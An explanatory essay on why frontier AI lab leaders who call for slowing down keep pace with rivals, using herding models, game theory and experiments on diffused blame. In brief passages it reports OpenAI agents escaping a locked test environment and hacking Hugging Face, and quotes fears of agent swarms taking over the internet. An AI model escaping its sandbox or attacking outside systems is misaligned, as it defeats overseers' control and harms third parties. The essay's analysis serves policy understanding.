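# Reputational herding among AI lab leaders and the difficulty of slowing down alone

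## Why do AI leaders who say they want a slower pace keep going?

Reputational herding means following one's peers because observers judge a decision partly by whether others made the same one. A banker whose bad loans resemble every other bank's can expect more forgiveness than one who went wrong alone. Economists developed the idea to explain the behavior of managers and investors. It may also apply to artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most capable systems. Their leaders say publicly that the work is moving too fast, yet each company keeps roughly the same pace as its rivals.

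These companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their tendency to develop and release models at similar speeds is called the common pace. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities advance, and a pause is a slowdown that stops the advance for a time. "Pacing", a term the industry adopted in 2026, means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. The leaders say they cannot make a unilateral slowdown, in which a lab slows without any promise that rivals will match it.

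### What the leaders said in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, shared a stage at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript, Hassabis suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good "so that we can get this right societally", and added that it would take some coordination. Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, and said he would prefer Hassabis's forecast of five to ten. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down, he replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest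 would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

Hassabis went further in a second Davos appearance. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, he answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In the newsletter Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* summed up the week's message as one of helplessness.

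Over the summer the statements became more specific. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. It was the first frontier lab to call for such a mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under US government oversight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted. A week later OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace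 AI to give society time to adapt.

On 28 July, employees of the labs published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on ways of pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to a government because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The petition launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day it had 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

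Support was stronger among leaders than among staff. According to Andrew Trask's tally, which Mowshowitz reprints and which uses LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. This is weak evidence that voicing doubt still carried personal risk, since people keep their names off petitions for many reasons. Not every leader agreed. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was full of doom.

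Amodei made the fullest case for slowing down on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second reason is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposes three steps. First, each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic commits to this whatever other labs do. Next, frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would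 try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which might range from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

The replies to Amodei's essay came within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" after one hour, Altman agreed after two and a half that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of the replies Berkowitz quotes sets a rate of progress, a starting date or a condition that would trigger a slowdown, and he notes that the labs had yet to agree on what "slow" means. Altman did promise to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow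 down*), but evaluators watch a lab's work and do not by themselves slow it. Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that the labs could coordinate, whereas Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver or legislation (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Three days after the essay, Altman added that "pacing is not stopping" (Constantin, 2026).

### What public doubt leaves unexplained

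In September 2026, the heads of four rival frontier labs said within a day of each other that the industry should go slower. Before then, the labs may have kept going because each took the others' silence for confidence, as sometimes happens in groups where few members like the course they are on. That explanation fits poorly now that the doubts are largely public, and it is unclear why they change behaviour so little. Altman was still calling for limits on superintelligence on 30 November, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it.

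In most of the statements above, the leaders say only that it would be better if all the labs slowed down. They don't say that their own lab should slow down whatever the others do, so their words and actions conflict less than they seem to. Herding, in the strict sense, means choosing what others choose when one's own information favours something else. A chief executive who keeps going because he thinks a joint slowdown would be good but a lone one useless is acting on his own judgement of a bad situation. He would be herding only if he thought his lab should slow down alone but kept going because of what the others were doing.

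Rivals' choices can affect a lab's own choice in three ways. The first is through their direct effect on the lab's business and on safety, which economists call a payoff externality. If a competitor releases a better model, it takes customers, staff and investment, and if it releases a dangerous one, everybody bears the harm. The second is through information. A leader who sees rivals commit tens of billions of dollars to faster development may infer that they know something he doesn't, and set aside his own worries. This pattern of following other people's visible choices is called an information cascade. The third is through reputation. Boards, investors and the public cannot easily tell whether a leader's decision was wise, so they compare it with what other leaders did, and a mistake that everyone made looks more excusable than one made alone.

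Public doubt should affect each of these differently. It should weaken an information cascade, because rivals have now said what they think and labs no longer need to guess it from their spending. It does nothing to a payoff externality, since customers will still move to the better model. Its effect on reputation depends on the audience. Investors who hear four chief executives call for a slower pace may forgive the first to slow down, or they may keep penalizing whichever lab falls behind. The labs kept to their common pace after September, which counts against information as the main explanation but is consistent with the other two.

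### Two games

People who write about the labs usually mention the prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the term in July, and *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks the labs feel locked into one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. In the simplest version of the dilemma, two labs each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists lab A's first and lab B's second.

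| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A gets one more point by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

A coordination game can differ from the previous game in only one payoff. Here, a lab that races while the other slows gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the race is so dangerous that winning is worth less.

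| Coordination game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Slowing is now a lab's best response if its rival slows, though racing is still best if the rival races. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both labs slowing or both racing, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A does better by slowing when *p* is greater than one half.

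The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A has no reason to slow even if it is certain that B will, and a promise has little effect unless somebody can punish the lab that breaks it. A slowdown then needs a law, or some other penalty large enough to make slowing the better choice. In a coordination game, believable information about the other side can be enough. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, described this sort of remedy when he signed the July petition. He wrote that it helps to "establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows of the possible need to coordinate and knows that the others know. Embedded evaluators could also help by letting each lab check that the others are keeping their word.

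The leaders' statements do not show whether they are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. Players in both games prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, so Hassabis's "I think so" is consistent with either. It would be more informative to ask what a lab would do if it knew that its rivals had already slowed. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out suggests a coordination game between those two, with something closer to a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. However, a leader who planned to cheat would express the same confidence.

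The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the usual picture. "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma", he wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints. He argues that the situation is so dangerous that nobody at a frontier lab should be doing capabilities research, and that one lab's stopping makes it easier for others to stop. This goes further than calling the situation a coordination game. If the payoff when both labs race in the second table were −1 instead of 1, slowing would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Irving grants that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz did not think things had reached that point, though he was a lot less confident of this than two weeks earlier.

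Reputation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If observers dock two points from any leader who stands alone, whether by racing or by slowing, the lone racer's payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma falls from 4 to 2, and the lone slower's from 0 to −2. Slowing is now A's best choice if B slows, but A needs to be at least 75% sure that B will slow before it is worth the risk. On these made-up numbers, a fear of standing out makes a slowdown hard to begin and, once most labs have joined, hard to leave.

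### The objection that any lab could stop

When the July petition appeared, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Minton Beddoes had put the same point to Amodei in January. On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know that their calls for a slower pace were a bid to capture the regulators.

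The labs usually reply that if one of them slowed down alone, less cautious rivals would gain ground and the world would be no safer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that no single company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want government-backed verification, with the same rules applied to everyone at the same time. Amodei writes that the democracies can slow down by as much as US companies' lead over China, but that Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. By the same logic, a lab that leads its American rivals could slow down somewhat without falling behind them.

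One reason to suspect self-interest is that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, points this out in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and writes that Amodei is very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the share offering. Altman did delay OpenAI's offering, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay in raising money was a real cost, and OpenAI accepted it without any promise from a rival. But a lab can postpone a share sale and still train its models as fast as before.

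It is hard to judge from leaders' statements whether labs cannot stop or are merely unwilling to accept the losses from stopping, because leaders would say much the same things in either case. The losses a lab takes when it does hold back are better evidence. The little such evidence available includes OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

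## Why might a manager follow rivals against their own judgement?

The two-point penalty for standing alone, which turned the prisoner's dilemma above into a coordination game, was hypothetical. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how a real penalty could arise even if nobody wants to punish nonconformity. In their model, managers copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Society loses, but the managers are behaving rationally because they care about their reputations in the job market.

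### Two managers and one investment

The model has two managers, here called Ada and Ben, who work for different firms. Each has to decide whether to make the same investment, which will either pay off or fail. Ada decides first, and Ben sees her choice before making his own. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb", in the model's terms, and not even the managers know which. Each also gets a private signal, good or bad, about the investment, such as the conclusion of their own research. A smart manager's signal is informative and a dumb manager's is noise.

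The signals of smart managers are also correlated. The lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describe smart managers as observing "a piece of the same truth". If that piece is misleading, they all go wrong together, whereas dumb managers make their mistakes separately.

Eventually everyone learns whether the investment was good, even if neither firm made it. Evaluators, meaning employers and the wider job market, never see the signals, so they use both managers' choices and the outcome to estimate how likely each manager is to be smart. Each manager wants the estimate of their own ability to be as high as possible and doesn't care about their firm's profits.

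Suppose the investment is equally likely to pay off or fail, and each manager is equally likely to be smart or dumb. A smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time, a dumb manager's is a coin toss, and two smart managers always get the same signal. A manager of unknown ability therefore gets a correct signal 65% of the time, halfway between 80% and 50%.

Ada has nobody to copy. If evaluators assume that her choice reveals her signal, they raise their estimate of the chance that she is smart from 0.50 to 0.62 when she is right and lower it to 0.29 when she is wrong. Their estimate averages 0.50 if she acts on her signal and 0.40 if she acts against it. She therefore acts on it, and Ben can tell from her choice which signal she had.

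Suppose that Ada invests and Ben's signal is bad. Suppose also, for now, that evaluators expect Ben to act on his own signal, so they infer a good signal if he invests and a bad one if he abstains. The four pairings of their abilities are equally likely at the start. For an investment that fails, the table shows how likely each pairing was to produce the signals that evaluators infer.

| Pairing | Both invest (two good signals) | Only Ada invests (hers good, Ben's bad) |
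|---|---|---|
| Both smart | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ada smart, Ben dumb | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ada dumb, Ben smart | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Both dumb | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If Ben invested with Ada and lost, the pairings in which he is smart account for 0.30 of the 0.65, so his chance of being smart is 0.46. If he abstained and was right, those pairings account for 0.40 of the 0.75, so his chance is 0.53. The same calculation for an investment that pays off gives Ben's other possible reputations.

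| | Investment pays off | Investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ben invests with Ada | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Ben abstains alone | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The example is symmetrical, so Ben would also end up at 0.13 if Ada had abstained and he had invested alone and lost.

Ben's bad signal and Ada's good one cancel out, so he thinks the investment has an even chance of success. His reputation would average 0.56 if he invests (halfway between 0.65 and 0.46) and 0.33 if he abstains, so he does better by investing despite his bad signal. If his signal had been good, he would have had even more reason to invest, with 0.60 for investing and 0.24 for abstaining.

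But if Ben invests whatever his signal, his investment is no evidence that his signal was good. Once evaluators understand that he always copies Ada, his reputation stays at 0.50 whether the investment pays off or fails. That is less than the 0.56 he could get from evaluators who took investing as a sign of a good signal, but more than the 0.33 he can expect from abstaining, provided that evaluators would take an unexpected abstention to mean that his signal was bad. This is the herding equilibrium, in which Ben keeps copying Ada, evaluators keep expecting him to, and neither has a reason to change.

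Dissent hurts a manager's reputation because smart managers' signals are correlated. In this example two smart managers never disagree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is dumb. Before anyone knows how the investment turned out, Ben's chance of being smart is 0.60 if he and Ada seem to have had the same signal and 0.33 if they seem to have had different ones. After a disagreement, the outcome makes one manager look more likely to be smart and the other less likely. Even if it proves Ben right, his chance rises only to 0.53, barely above where it started. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability.

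They also write that a shared mistake raises a manager's reputation, because evaluators blame bad luck that struck two capable people. In this example, it lowers Ben's reputation slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46, if evaluators read choices as signals. With the other numbers unchanged, a shared failure would raise his reputation only if smart managers were right less than 75% of the time. At 70%, his reputation ends at 0.53 if he fails with Ada and 0.47 if he is right alone. John Maynard Keynes remarked that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. In the model, this is literally true only where even able people are often wrong, and forecasting the effects of advanced AI is plausibly such a field.

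Ben protects his reputation at shareholders' expense. Suppose the investment gains $8 million if it succeeds and loses $10 million if it fails. Based on Ada's good signal alone, it has a 65% chance of success and gains $1.7 million on average. Ben's bad signal lowers that chance to 50%, so the investment loses $1 million on average. Ben invests anyway, though he would not if he owned the firm. This differs from an information cascade, in which people have a stake in the outcome and copy others because that makes a good outcome more likely.

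Herding wastes more information as the number of managers grows. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that if many managers decide in turn, all of them imitate the first. In the example, Ada is wrong 35% of the time, and everyone after her is then wrong too. If a long line of managers pooled their signals, they would learn what the smart ones had seen and be wrong only 20% of the time.

Moreno de Barreda mentions in passing that, because Ben doesn't care about profits, there is also an equilibrium in which he always does the opposite of Ada. Evaluators learn just as little about him from this as they would if he always copied her. Scharfstein and Stein's managers conform because evaluators expect conformity and think worse of those who depart from it. So which choice is safe for a manager's reputation depends partly on what evaluators have come to regard as normal.

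### Do the signals have to be correlated?

Suppose that smart managers' signals are independent, so that two smart managers can disagree because one was unlucky. Evaluators then judge Ben's record without regard to Ada's choice. As with Ada, they put his chance of being smart at 0.62 if he was right and 0.29 if he was wrong. If Ben gets a bad signal after Ada has invested, he still thinks the odds are even, so he can expect 0.45 whether he invests or abstains. He therefore has no reason to copy her. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires smart managers' errors to be somewhat correlated.

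Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the tie occurs only if the investment starts with exactly even odds. If everyone initially gives it a 60% chance of paying off, the two signals still cancel out, but Ben now believes the chance is 60%. Investing gives him 0.48 and abstaining 0.42, so he follows Ada even though the signals are independent. Ottaviani and Sørensen also prove that, in a long enough line of managers, a herd is certain to form whatever the starting odds. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) published a two-page reply in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*.

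With starting odds of 60%, Ben has reason to copy Ada against his own signal only when she invests. If she abstains and his signal is good, he again ends up at 60%, but this time he does better by acting on his signal and investing. Managers therefore set aside their own signal to copy a rival only when the rival's choice agrees with what people already believed. If investors already think that building AI faster will probably be profitable, a lab that speeds up will attract imitators more easily than one that slows down.

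The criticism is correct about the mathematics, but it changes the meaning of "reputational". When signals are independent, evaluators judge Ben only by whether he was right. Ada's choice matters to him as evidence of what will turn out to be right, but if they are both wrong, her having made the same choice doesn't protect his reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge this when they reserve the phrase "sharing-the-blame" for the effect of correlated signals. Herding with independent signals is closer to an information cascade among people who want to look clever. The kind of reputational herding that matters for AI labs does need something like Scharfstein and Stein's correlation.

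In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, even Ada, who has nobody to follow, acts on her signal only if the starting odds are not too lopsided, which in the example means between 35% and 65%. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 90% chance of getting through another year of rapid development without a visible disaster. A leader who then receives a bad signal still puts that chance at 83%, so going ahead remains the choice more likely to look right, even if the disaster would be bad enough to make stopping the wiser decision. Evaluators in these models count how often a manager is right and ignore how much was at stake, so a manager who wants to impress them will neglect unlikely catastrophes.

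### When reputation rewards standing out

Ben copies Ada partly because he has no idea whether he is any good. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, gave managers some private knowledge of their own ability and found that enough of it reverses the result. Ottaviani and Sørensen work out the turning point for the case in which smart managers always see the same thing. If evaluators give every manager a chance *θ* of being smart, a manager breaks with the herd when he privately puts his own chance above

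*θ* / (1 − *θ*(1 − *θ*)).

When *θ* is one half, as in the example, the threshold is two thirds. A manager who is 80% sure of his ability and disagrees with Ada would have a reputation of 0.67 after dissenting if evaluators recognized his confidence. That is higher than the 0.50 he gets by following.

If signals are independent, the threshold in the example falls to 55%. Blame-sharing therefore makes a manager follow the herd when he would otherwise dissent if his confidence is between 55% and 67%. Outside that range, it does not change his decision.

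Not all dissenting managers are able, however. Because confident managers dissent, dissent becomes a sign of confidence, and some managers who doubt their own ability contradict their predecessors to appear confident. Avery and Chevalier call this "anti-herding", and it wastes information just as herding does. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* describes how decision-makers concerned about their careers similarly contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often, and how some refuse free advice. Their advisers respond by slanting their recommendations.

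How a manager uses his own information can also depend on how long he has been in the job. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modeled a manager who makes a series of decisions about one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on he exaggerates his own information, because a fast learner would act boldly on it. Later he becomes too conservative and will not change his investments when new information arrives, because a sharp change would suggest that he had misjudged things before. This stubbornness can look like herding when several managers started out in the same direction, but it doesn't depend on what they see each other do. A lab leader who has spent years arguing for rapid scaling could find it embarrassing to slow down even if he had no rivals.

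Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, models managers who fear dismissal. Most managers in an industry use a standard method, and a better but unfamiliar one becomes available. Evaluators can judge a manager who uses the standard method more accurately than one who innovates, because they can compare him with many others. An average manager who would lose his job only if he looked bad stays with the herd and passes up the better method, because an accurate comparison will show that he is adequate. A very able manager innovates because he can be confident of looking good under either method. A very poor one also innovates, because an accurate comparison would expose him and a less accurate one might not.

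### How well do the heads of AI labs fit the model?

Ben owns no part of his firm, but a large enough stake would change his mind. Suppose being known as smart rather than dumb is worth $3 million to him in future pay. By copying Ada he keeps one sixth of that, the gap between 0.50 and 0.33, or $500,000. If copying costs the firm $1 million on average, he would need to own more than half of it to act on his own signal, but if it costs $1 billion, he would need only a little more than 0.05%. The large labs make decisions on this scale, so a founder with even a modest holding has little reason to herd for the sake of his next job.

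The leaders differ a good deal in how much of their companies they own and control. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, so its board cannot remove him against his will. He is about as far from Ben's position as a chief executive can be. He has also complained of his rivals' gloom, so he is probably pressing ahead out of conviction. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and later that year its board dismissed him, then reinstated him within days. Demis Hassabis answered to Alphabet's management when he ran Google DeepMind. The model fits Altman and Hassabis better, though neither would have had much trouble finding other work.

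A large stake also doesn't free a founder from other people's opinions. Frontier labs need far more money than their founders have, and a fall in investors' confidence lowers the value of the founder's shares and makes the next round of computing harder to pay for. Reputation then affects the company's finances rather than the founder's career. The stake also gives the founder a direct interest in keeping customers from moving to a rival. Bikhchandani and Sharma leave aside such payoff externalities as unimportant in financial markets, apart from cases like bank runs, but they are hard to ignore for AI labs.

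So the model's single job market has to give way to several audiences, who judge different things:

- **Investors** compare labs with one another on revenue and on the performance of their models. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe how a manager whose pay falls when she trails a benchmark will move toward that benchmark, even apart from any doubt about her ability. A lab that must raise money against its rivals' results is in a similar position.
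- **Boards** can forgive a shared failure more easily than a lone one, but they matter only where they can dismiss the chief executive.
- **Recruits** pull both ways. Some researchers would rather work for a cautious lab. Others want to work on the most capable models, which a lab that slows down alone may cease to have.
- **Governments** may see a lone slowdown as proof of sincerity. David Sacks's challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic in September implied as much. They may also see it as a gift to China.

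Investors probably come closest to Scharfstein and Stein's evaluators. They can't easily tell whether a leader's judgement of the technology is sound, they can compare that leader with a few close rivals, and their opinion has immediate consequences.

The assumption that managers don't know their own ability looks doubtful for people who have founded successful companies. Founders tend to think well of themselves, so two-thirds confidence in their own judgement is not a high threshold for dissent. But the threshold rises with public reputation. If evaluators give both leaders an 80% chance of being smart, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula puts it at 95%. A celebrated leader who contradicts an equally celebrated one has much more to lose than an unknown founder, because observers will conclude that one of them is overrated.

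The judgements of capable lab leaders seem likely to be correlated. They read much the same research, hire from the same pool and watch the same measures of progress, so a surprise that caught one of them would probably catch the others. A shared mistake looks excusable when capable leaders tend to be wrong together.

The assumption that signals are private is harder to defend. Ben's evaluators have to guess his signal from his choice, but four of the labs' leaders have voiced their doubts in public. After a disaster, none of them could plausibly say that nobody had seen it coming, so their statements should reduce the protection they get from having acted together. How much depends on whether the audience believes them. A leader gives up little by calling for a slower pace, and investors who pay more attention to spending than to essays may still read a large order for chips as a sign of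 confidence.

Timing is a more serious problem for a leader considering a slowdown. Ben's evaluators learn how the investment turned out even if he abstains, which raises their rating of him from 0.33 to 0.53 when he was right. An investor judging a lab may not wait that long. A slowdown sets a lab back within the next few model releases, but the danger it was meant to avoid may appear years later or not at all. If one lab slows down and no disaster follows, observers can't tell whether the slowdown was unnecessary or everyone was lucky. Before the outcome is known, evaluators rate Ben at 0.60 if he appears to agree with Ada and 0.33 if he appears to disagree, so impatient evaluators increase the pressure to conform.

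Labs decide repeatedly, each watching the others, rather than once and in a fixed order, and a lab that is second one month may be first the next. This matters because herding in the original model works in both directions, so if Ada abstains, Ben does too. If reputation is the main thing keeping the labs at a common pace, then when a lab that investors admire deliberately slows down, it should become safer for the others to slow down too. If competition for customers is the main thing, the others are more likely to use the slowdown to try to get ahead.

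### Would a prize for being right alone break the herd?

Ben gains little by being right alone, because evaluators care only about the chance that he is smart. But employers and investors may value a manager most when he is the only smart one. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume this and find that the second manager always opposes the first if being the only smart one is worth enough. If it isn't, herding may result.

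Suppose that, in the worked example, a manager known to be the only smart one of the pair is worth *v* times as much as a smart manager whose rival is also smart. If *v* is below about 2.5, Ben copies Ada as before. If it is above about 3.8, copying is no longer stable, and he acts on his own signal. Between those values, either pattern can last, depending on which one the evaluators expect. If *v* is above about 10.7, Ben has an incentive to oppose Ada even when his signal agrees with hers, so a very large prize distorts his choice in the opposite direction.

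Yoon (2007), in *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, reaches a simpler rule by leaving out ability and rewarding forecasters for results. Two forecasters each gain 1 if both are right and lose 1 if both are wrong. A forecaster who is right alone gains *γ*, and one who is wrong alone loses *φ*, both larger than 1. If the second forecaster's signal contradicts the first's and the two signals are equally reliable, she has an even chance of being right either way. Following is then worth zero on average, and dissenting is worth (*γ* − *φ*)/2. She follows if the penalty for being wrong alone is larger than the reward for being right alone, and dissents if it is smaller.

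Here too, the second forecaster becomes contrarian if the reward is too large, especially when information is poor. If each signal is right 60% of the time and the penalty is 2, a reward above 5.75 leads her to contradict the first forecaster even when their signals agree. At 80% accuracy, the reward must pass 47. Yoon suggests that the penalty weighs more for people with good reputations or tasks that look easy, because they have much to lose and little to gain. The reverse holds for people who are unknown or have hard tasks. The heads of AI labs are famous and have a very hard task, so this rule doesn't settle whether the penalty or the reward weighs more for them.

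An AI lab that backs a training method its rivals have dismissed can take much of the market if the method works, so one would expect leaders to be willing to differ on such bets. The reward for being right alone about danger is much less certain. Suppose a lab that slows down and is proved right has only a one-in-four chance of getting credit for it, because the danger may appear too late or the lab may have run out of money by then. Under Yoon's payoffs, the reward would have to be more than four times the penalty to make dissent worthwhile.

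It is also unclear who would reward a lab for having been cautious. Customers seldom pay a company extra because another company had an accident, although some might switch to it because they trusted it more. A government could favor the cautious lab in its contracts or exempt it from new restrictions. But a disaster serious enough to prove one lab right might well lead governments to restrict all of them, and the cautious lab, having already given up its place at the frontier, would then gain little.

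## How does acting together spread the blame for harm?

When many people or firms make the same mistake, each is blamed less. This blame-sharing has causes besides the judgements of ability in Scharfstein and Stein's model. People feel less responsible for harm that they think would have happened without them, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This can ease a leader's conscience even when nobody is watching. Authorities that would close one offending company may also be unwilling to close a whole industry, and that leniency can tempt even a leader who feels fully responsible.

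### Harm that would happen anyway

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy mice. Of these, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Everyone in a group chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. (They were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

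Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% agreed to the killing, compared with 58.6% of those in groups of eight. Every group lost all its mice. Most of the difference in deaths between groups and individuals came from the rule that one person's agreement was enough to kill all of a group's mice. Even if people in groups had agreed at the same 46% rate as people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been only 0.7%. Being in a group raised the rate of agreement by 12.6 percentage points, which is a large but not overwhelming effect.

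Falk and colleagues explain the rise by how likely people thought their own choice was to decide the outcome. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the other seven will all refuse also thinks that her refusal has a 10% chance of saving the mice. If she cares only about consequences, she will turn down the €10 only if the deaths matter to her more than ten times as much as the money. The participants' answers fit this account. The less likely they thought they were to decide the outcome, the more often they took the money. But some people didn't reason this way, and 17.9% of those who were certain their choice made no difference still refused.

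The same thing happened when people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% did. When the groups chose again, the share rose by another 12.5 points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

In another version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. About 95% took the money if someone before them had destroyed the donation, compared with about 32% if nobody had. Of the 30 people who went first, 17 gave up the money in the first round, and 15 of those 17 saw someone later destroy the donation. In the second round, the share of first movers who took the money rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. A lab that slowed down alone and watched its rivals carry on might be equally reluctant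 to slow down again.

Reputation explains little of this. Participants in the mouse experiment collected their pay in sealed envelopes, and neither the other participants nor the staff who handed out the envelopes knew what anyone had earned. People weren't necessarily making a mistake either, because once the donation was gone, taking €10 did no further harm. The same defense may work for a lab if one careless lab is enough to cause the disaster. But if the danger also grows with the number of labs at the frontier, or with how hard they push one another, a lab that slows down alone removes some of it.

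### Does a clear norm defeat the excuse?

Economists call the argument "If I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO". He added that this didn't excuse what he had done.

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments on whether people justify selfish choices with the excuse that someone else would make them anyway. They conclude that a clear social norm may limit the excuse's effect. They stated the result more firmly in the 2017 working paper, which reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where there was no such norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

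A later experiment found that a norm against causing harm was not enough to prevent it. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade canceled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by abstaining, 83% of participants tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains. That share fell to 32% when each could make at most three trades, and to 16% when each could make only one. Participants disapproved of the trading about equally in all three markets, but they were less likely to act on that disapproval when abstaining could not prevent a trade.

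Trading was just as heavy in groups made up only of people with moderate moral scruples, so it was not due to a few unscrupulous traders. Ziegler and colleagues also told some participants that many people had traded at the same point in an earlier session, and told others that few had. Those who expected more people to trade traded more themselves.

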